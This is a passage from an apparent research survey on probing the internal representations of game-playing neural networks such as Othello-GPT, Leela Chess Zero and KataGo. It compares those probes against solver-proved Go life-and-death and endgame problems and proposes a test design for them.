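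Li and colleagues then tried to read the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% they had on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board in a form that linear probes couldn't read.

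Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move instead of by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white on the same network.

A little algebra explains why. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then

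$$c = m\,t,$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ separately. A linear probe can only compute $am + bt + d$ for some fixed $a$, $b$ and $d$. For black discs this has to be positive, both when $m = t = 1$ and when $m = t = -1$. Adding those two conditions gives $d > 0$. For white discs it has to be negative, both when $m = 1, t = -1$ and when $m = -1, t = 1$, and adding those gives $d < 0$. No linear probe can satisfy both.

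A probe with a hidden layer can multiply $m$ by $t$. The successful probes of Li and colleagues probably did this to compute a disc's colour from the network's representation of whose disc it was, as Nanda suggests in the post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses this information. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations so that one disc appeared to change owner, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Because changing the activations changed the predicted moves as expected, this result is much stronger evidence than the 99.6% that the network uses the information.

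The network doesn't always need the whole board, though. In the second half of a game, it often found all the legal moves before the layer where the probes could first read every square correctly. Nanda and colleagues think it may have shortcuts for nearly full boards. A Go network could likewise use an accurate eye count in some positions and a rough rule based on local shape in others.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retests the Othello probes against a floor, which is how well a probe could do by assuming that no disc ever flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" had an accuracy of 0.99 and recovered 92% of the possible improvement over that floor. So the probe reads more than which player first put a disc on each square.

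For atari in Go, it would help to have a similar baseline, such as the score of a probe that sees only the four points next to a stone. How far a full probe closes the gap between that baseline and a perfect score would depend on how well it handles long chains.

### Labelling Go positions by the player to move

Go networks, like those trained on Othello, probably represent stones as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. KataGo's input already labels stones this way, and Nanda notes that Du's analysis of Go networks made the same observation. Anyone who probes a Go network should therefore label groups as the mover's or the opponent's, or swap the colours so that Black is always to move.

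How much a probe suffers from labels based on Black and White, rather than on the player to move, depends on the concept. Suppose a network stores whether the player to move will own a point at the end of the game, and a researcher trains a linear probe to predict whether Black will own it. The stored signal will correlate with the label positively when Black is to move and negatively when White is. If each colour is to move in half the positions, the AUC could be close to 0.5 even if the network's prediction is perfect.

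For a rare concept, the same mistake can be almost invisible. Suppose 4% of stones are in atari, half of them black, and the label is "black stone in atari". A probe that recognises atari but can't tell the colours apart ranks every positive example above the 96% of stones that aren't in atari, and ties with the 2% that are white and in atari. Its AUC is

$$\frac{96 + \tfrac12\cdot 2}{98} \approx 0.99.$$

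The score looks excellent, but the probe doesn't identify which player is about to lose stones. Testing a single probe only on chains in atari would reveal this problem, but separate scores for positions with Black and White to move would not if the researcher trained a separate probe for each.

### When later layers override the right move

Even a concept that influences a network may not decide its move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* showed that Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, stores future moves in its activations for the squares where the pieces will land, and that changing these activations affects which move it chooses. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong.

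The researchers used the logit lens to see which move each of the network's 15 layers would choose. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, at least one middle layer had the right move but the final output didn't. They kept only puzzles where the network played the rest of the winning line correctly once the first move was made for it.

The look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could read the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Patching the activations for that move still affected the probability of the right first move. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last step of the final layer.

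Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduced the network's response to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety is one reason the network missed the solution, but not that it was the only reason. With the same push, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Chess puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive network will find some answers it hadn't already worked out. On an ordinary mix of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions with the push and lost 129.

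Wu's small Go network, which sometimes ran from ladders that its input marked as working, may have had a similar problem. KataGo's failure with circular groups looks different. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head correctly rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose, whereas KataGo's value head is badly wrong about circular groups. This suggests that KataGo's mistake happens before the network chooses a move.

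The logit lens could help check this. If it decodes the move that saves the ring from KataGo's middle layers but not from later ones, a better probe might warn of the mistake. If it doesn't decode that move from any layer, the information may never have been in the network.

### A thousand atari pairs for a Go language model

The most direct recent test of atari is in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, where Chen, Deng and Paullada tested LoGos, a language model with seven billion parameters that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. It reads the moves and the board as text. They trained it further on 9,398 moves from the commentary that Tomlin and colleagues had used, adding atari labels computed from the board. For each candidate move, the model writes a Go term, an estimated chance of winning and a comment.

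The test has 1,000 matched pairs of positions. In each pair, a certain move gives atari in one position but not in the other, where one stone has been moved. Moving the stone also makes the move much worse. According to KataGo, the move wins 48.0% of the time on average where it gives atari and 4.6% where it doesn't, while a good move elsewhere stays at about 50%.

| Label where the move is atari | Label where it isn't | Share of pairs |
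|---|---|---|
| Atari | Atari | 58.1% |
| Atari | Not atari (both correct) | 14.6% |
| Not atari | Atari | 1.5% |
| Not atari | Not atari | 25.8% |

The model labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, whereas flipping a coin for each position would have got 25%. It did somewhat better on single positions, with 72.7% correct when there was an atari and 40.4% when there wasn't. It did badly on pairs because it gave both positions the same label 84% of the time. When the labels differed, they were nearly always the right way round, so the moved stone did have some effect on its answers.

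The model recognised real ataris less often against larger chains, with a rate of 69.8% for two stones, 64.9% for three, 63.3% for four and 58.0% for five or more. The last figure comes from only 119 positions, but the gap between the smallest and largest chains is bigger than chance would usually produce. The model might have trouble following long chains to their liberties, as Chen and colleagues suggest. But all these positions contain a real atari, so the model might instead just be less inclined to use the word "atari" for large chains.

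The labels were also related to which moves the model rated higher. Its estimated chances of winning were mostly close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers compared two moves only when the estimate was above 50% for one and below 50% for the other. This left 87 cases among the positions where the move isn't atari. The model wrongly rated the bad move higher in 59 of the 65 cases where it had labelled that move atari, and in 11 of the 22 where it hadn't.

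The researchers also tested 500 positions where the bad move really is atari but the opponent can safely ignore it. The model preferred the bad move in 19 of the 26 usable cases where it had correctly labeled it atari, and in 5 of the 19 where it hadn't. The model seems to favor moves it labels atari, whether or not they are good.

These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the label causes the preference. The same feature of a position could lead the model both to write "atari" and to rate the move highly. Because the model writes the term before the chance of winning, a researcher could easily test this by filling in the opposite term and checking whether the estimate changes.

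These results concern only what a language model writes. Its activations might contain the right information even when it writes the wrong word. The model also has a different design from KataGo or Leela Zero and plays from text, so its errors aren't evidence that those engines miscount liberties.

The pairs would be very useful for probing a Go engine, since they are public and each comes with a full legal history of moves. Leela Zero would be a better subject than KataGo, because it doesn't receive liberties as input and the researchers used KataGo's evaluations to select the positions. The dataset would need more long chains, though, since very few of the threatened chains have more than four stones.

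## Life-and-death problems with proved answers as a test of networks and probes

If a researcher uses KataGo's own evaluations to label positions for a probe, a dying group that KataGo wrongly rates as safe will be labelled "alive". A probe will then be marked wrong if it detects the danger in KataGo's hidden layers and right if it copies KataGo's mistake. Because these labels treat KataGo as correct by definition, no experiment that uses them can find a case where the network contains the correct status but plays the wrong move.

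Engine labels are fine for finding where a network stores its own evaluation. They are probably also good enough for most of a probe's training data, since strong engines judge most groups correctly. But the test positions need labels from another source, and the safest is a solver, a program that proves its answer by checking every reply that could matter. A second engine isn't a safe source, because engines can share errors, as they do with circular groups. Deeper search helps only if it reaches the end of the fight.

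### Relevance zones

On a 19×19 board, a solver may have to answer hundreds of attacking moves. Older solvers needed a person to mark the area to search. If the area was too large, the search took too long, and if it was too small, the result could be wrong.

Shih, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, found a way for the solver to work out the area itself. They call this set of points a relevance zone. If the stones inside it stay the same, the group is guaranteed to live whatever is on the rest of the board.

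In their small example, Black moves first and White has to live in a corner. O is a white stone, a dot is an empty point, and the question mark is a point outside the zone:

```
3  ?  O  O  O
2  O  .  .  O
1  .  O  O  .
   d  e  f  g
```

The solver finds the zone as follows:

1. It tries Black d1. White replies at e2, which joins all the white stones into one chain with eyes at f2 and g1. The chain now passes Benson's test for unconditional life, so the search stops. The zone for this line is the chain and its two eyes.
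2. Black's stone at d1 lies outside that zone, so it made no difference. White could answer any other move outside the zone with e2 as well, and the solver discards all those moves without trying them.
3. Black's only remaining options are e2, f2 and g1, and g1 would be illegal self-capture.
4. If Black plays e2 or f2, White answers at d1 and again has two eyes. White needed d1 this time, so the zone for these lines includes it.
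5. The zone for the starting position combines the zones of all these lines, which gives the 11 points in the diagram other than d3.

The guarantee holds because White can replay the same answers on any board that matches inside the zone. Stones outside the zone can interfere only by capturing stones inside it or by making one of White's answers illegal. Here the lone stone at d2 has two liberties inside the zone, d1 and e2, so no single move outside can capture it.

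Sometimes the solver must enlarge a zone to keep this guarantee. In another of the 2021 examples, a white chain has one liberty inside the zone and one just outside. On a board where Black already occupied the outer liberty, Black could capture the chain immediately, so the solver adds that point to the zone.

Relevance zones would be useful for testing probes. A researcher could change any stones outside the zone and the group would still live, so a reliable probe should still classify it as alive. The stones inside the zone are enough to settle the group's status, so the zone also shows how much of the board a network needs to process.

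This is only an upper limit, because a different proof may give a smaller zone. In *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) solved 10,000 positions on a 7×7 board repeatedly, each time barring the solver from using one more point. The average zone shrank from 26.5 points to 22.8.

The method counts only unconditional life as success, leaving out seki and ko, and a failed search does not prove that a group is dead. To label a group as dead, a researcher would need a separate proof that the attacker can capture it.

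### Classic problems and misjudged patterns

Shih's team tested their solvers on 106 problems from Cho Chikun's dictionary, chosen so that none required ko or seki. With five minutes per problem, an older program that relied on hand-marked areas solved 11. A solver with relevance zones and a network trained for the task solved 68. Storing the zone patterns and reusing them in other positions raised this to 83.

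The choice of network made a big difference. With a network from ELF OpenGo, the 2021 solver solved none of the problems without relevance zones and 36 with them. ELF's network was trained to win whole games but not to win them quickly, so it can lead a solver into much longer proofs.

The network trained for the task is tiny, with five residual blocks of 64 channels. It learned from 2,946 problems in another book to estimate whether a group can reach unconditional life within a given number of moves. Its errors therefore can't be attributed to KataGo, but they show how a network can misjudge a group whose status is certain.

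The 2025 study by Shih and colleagues gives a separate reason for each of the two answers that differed from the book's:

- **A missing answer.** White has to save a group and may need to sacrifice four stones. The book gives one correct first move, but the solvers proved that a second one also works.
- **A different goal.** The book lists a certain move as a failure because it sacrifices two stones and leaves Black with less territory. Black's group still lives, which is all the solvers were trying to prove.

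A researcher who took labels from the book would mark a network wrong for finding either move. In the second case, the researcher also has to decide whether the label means "this move saves the group" or "this is the best move".

The network's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In the problem with the missing answer, the value was wrong after each of the first two moves of both solutions, then correct after the third. The network made worse errors on the rarest shapes. Three of the study's seven problems involve *ishinoshita* ("under the stones"), or a shape much like it, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays in the space they leave to capture stones in return. In one of these three problems, the network gave White 0.99 in a position where Black was winning. In another, it gave Black 0.99 after the move that saves White.

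Search corrected both errors. After the move that saves White, Black's value eventually fell from 0.99 to −0.95. The network's policy had ranked that move second, with a probability of 11%, even though its value was badly wrong. A probe study should record both policy and value, because they can fail separately.

Shih and colleagues suspect that such shapes were too rare in the training data. The training target may also have contributed. If a group needs more moves to live than the network's limit allows, a low value is correct for that target even though the group is alive. This might partly explain why the value recovered after the third move, when less of the solution remained.

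### KataGo's errors in solved endgames

The best measurements of KataGo's errors against proved answers come from endgame puzzles. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 puzzles from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Most of the board is settled, so the puzzles test whether KataGo can compare many small gains, not whether it can judge life and death.

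An exact solver splits the board into independent areas, solves each one and works out the best order of play. Husna and Müller also used modified versions of the puzzles, with clearer borders between the areas, and two larger sets of easier positions. They compared a weak KataGo network with 6 blocks and a strong one with 18. The table shows how often KataGo chose a move that wasn't optimal, averaged over five runs:

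| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 60% | 56% | 42% | 26% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 65% | 59% | 38% | 23% |
| 126 positions from perfect play | 22% | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 371 positions from simplified versions of one puzzle | 4% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The stronger network did much better than the weaker one, and search helped it more on the hard puzzles. But as Husna and Müller raised the search limit to 102,400 visits, the stronger network's results improved at first and then got worse.

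In one original puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% for every move, and after 25,600 visits it spent nearly all its search on a losing move. In a modified puzzle, it chose a winning move after a moderate search, then switched to a losing one. Its estimates for winning and losing moves were so similar that the choice seems to have been partly luck.

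KataGo also played from 120 of the easier positions against the solver and kept the win in 109 (90.8%). *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) gives the search limit as 100 visits per move, while the later paper gives 500. Husna suggests that long corridors of territory confused KataGo in some of the losses. Every group in these games was already safe, so the errors don't measure how often KataGo misjudges life and death.

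### KataGo on life-and-death problems

*TsuGO*, a benchmark from August 2026, comes closer to measuring that. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) built it to study how language models search through life-and-death problems. For comparison, they ran KataGo on 300 of the problems, using an 18-block network and 200 visits. In one version KataGo chose from four possible first moves, and in the other it could play anywhere on the board.

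| Difficulty | Average length of solution | Correct with four options | Correct with the whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (15–11 kyu) | 2.8 moves | 97% | 49% |
| Medium (3 kyu and above) | 6.6 moves | 75% | 46% |
| Hard (5–6 dan) | 11.9 moves | 58% | 43% |

The whole-board scores probably understate KataGo's reading ability. It can solve the easy problems, since it got 97% of them right when given four options. KataGo picks moves to win the whole game, and the rest of the board in these problems is mostly empty, so a move elsewhere may be worth more than saving or killing a few stones in a corner.

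The scores with four options are more informative, though guessing would get 25%. A plain tree search without a neural network scored 33%, 32% and 22%, so the options aren't easy to tell apart. KataGo's 58% on hard problems is surprisingly low for a program that beats every professional, although it normally searches far more than 200 positions. Some errors may still come from KataGo sacrificing the group for an advantage elsewhere.

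The answers also aren't fully independent of KataGo. They come from published solutions, which five amateur players checked using KataGo. If this check removed some problems where KataGo's answer differed from the published one, KataGo's scores are too high.

A researcher can avoid the difficulty of moves elsewhere on the board by adding stones until the group's survival decides the game. Shih's team had to adapt their life-and-death problems in a similar way to test ELF's network, which had learned to play whole games with a komi of 7.5.

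An engine's answer to a hard problem can keep changing for a long time, as KataGo's did on Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. The problem is often considered the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves races between huge groups where a single liberty can matter, and an early choice can have effects a hundred moves later. In 2019 David Wu wrote on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm, that earlier engines, including KataGo's version from that June, almost completely failed to analyze it correctly.

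Wu trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70% of its self-play games from positions in the problem. By the end, it detected single-liberty differences in the main fights and had found new moves. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's evaluation now put White ahead by one or two. Its evaluations of some lines were still far too confident or too doubtful, and it sometimes needed tens of thousands of steps of search to settle on a good move.

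Friday9i's *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* announced the result of a much longer effort, in which a newer version of KataGo trained for 11 months. According to the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120, KataGo's main line runs for 205 moves and White wins by one point. The line stayed the same for the last seven months of training, despite attempts to make KataGo explore alternatives. The site calls the problem potentially solved but warns that KataGo may have overlooked a crucial move. The site had also, for a time, mistakenly adopted one of KataGo's lines as its own solution, as its *New Story Line 2022* explains. KataGo had preferred that line under a scoring method that treated two different lines as equal.

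None of these answers is a proof, so they shouldn't serve as labels. But the networks from before and after Wu's week of training would make a good comparison, almost the reverse of removing a concept from a chess network's training. If a probe could read the main groups' status much better from the later network, the earlier one probably didn't represent it well.

### A four-cell test for a probe

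Solved problems make it possible to compare a probe with the network's play on the same positions. A test could work like this:

1. For each problem, the researcher makes a matched pair of boards. A solver proves that the player to move can save the group on one board but not on the other.
2. The researcher adds stones elsewhere so that the group decides the game.
3. The network chooses a move without search on the board where the group can live. It is right if the solver has proved that the move saves the group.
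4. A probe trained on other positions classifies both boards. It is right only if it gets both correct, so a probe that always outputs "alive" fails every pair.

The numbers below are made up, for 200 pairs:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 110: status represented and possibly used | 30: status represented but unused, or the probe does its own reading |
| Probe wrong | 30: status stored in a form the probe can't read, or the network found the move from its shape | 30: status probably not represented |

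The 30 pairs where only the probe is right are the most interesting and the easiest to misinterpret. The researcher should train the same kind of probe on the raw board and on a network with random weights. If those probes solve 12 of the 30, those 12 are poor evidence about the network, because the original probe may be solving the problem itself.

For the other 18, the researcher could strengthen the signal the probe reads in the network's activations. If the network then gives the saving move a higher probability, later layers can use the signal, but originally it was too weak or something else outweighed it. If nothing changes, the network probably carries the information without using it, at least in that form.

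When both are wrong, the simplest explanation is that the network did not compute the group's status. A more flexible probe might find it, so the researcher should try one before drawing that conclusion. The 110 pairs where both are right don't prove that the network uses the status, because it could have chosen the right move from a familiar shape.

In this example, the network is wrong in 21% of the pairs where the probe is right and in 50% of those where the probe is wrong. The probe's errors therefore help predict the network's, but they can't directly serve as a warning during a game, when nobody knows the true status. A monitoring system could only look for disagreement, such as when the probe indicates danger but the network plays elsewhere. This might catch the 30 mistakes where the probe is right, but would probably miss the 30 where both are wrong.

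### Ordinary games and rare positions

A probe's average accuracy on ordinary games is a poor guide to how it would do in this test. In most games, a dead group has few liberties, little eye space and strong enemies all around it, so a probe can recognise it from these signs without any information about how the fight would go. Composers of life-and-death problems deliberately create positions where these signs are misleading.

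A probe can have a high AUC and still fail on every hard case. Suppose 1% of the dead groups in a test set are hard cases, and the probe rates all of them as safer than every living group. If it ranks the other 99% perfectly, its AUC is still 0.99.

Husna and Müller's results show the same effect in KataGo's play. Across all four sets, the strong network with 100 visits chose an optimal move in 97% of positions, but in the 44 original and modified puzzles it did so in only 75%. Those puzzles make up 8% of the positions but more than three quarters of the errors.

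Researchers would need many more solved problems to measure precisely how often a probe is right when the network is wrong. If a network failed on a quarter of Shih's 83 problems, they would have only about 21 mistakes to study. If the probe were right on about half of those, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Shih's team has published complete proofs for the seven problems they analysed, and each proof contains many positions. Lin and colleagues also describe published proofs for 16 openings of 7×7 Killall-Go, a variant in which Black tries to capture every white stone. KataGo can play on small boards, so these proofs could supply many test positions. However, they contain only positions where White can live, so researchers would have to prove examples of dead groups separately. A 7×7 board is also too small for the very large groups that KataGo is best known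 for misjudging.
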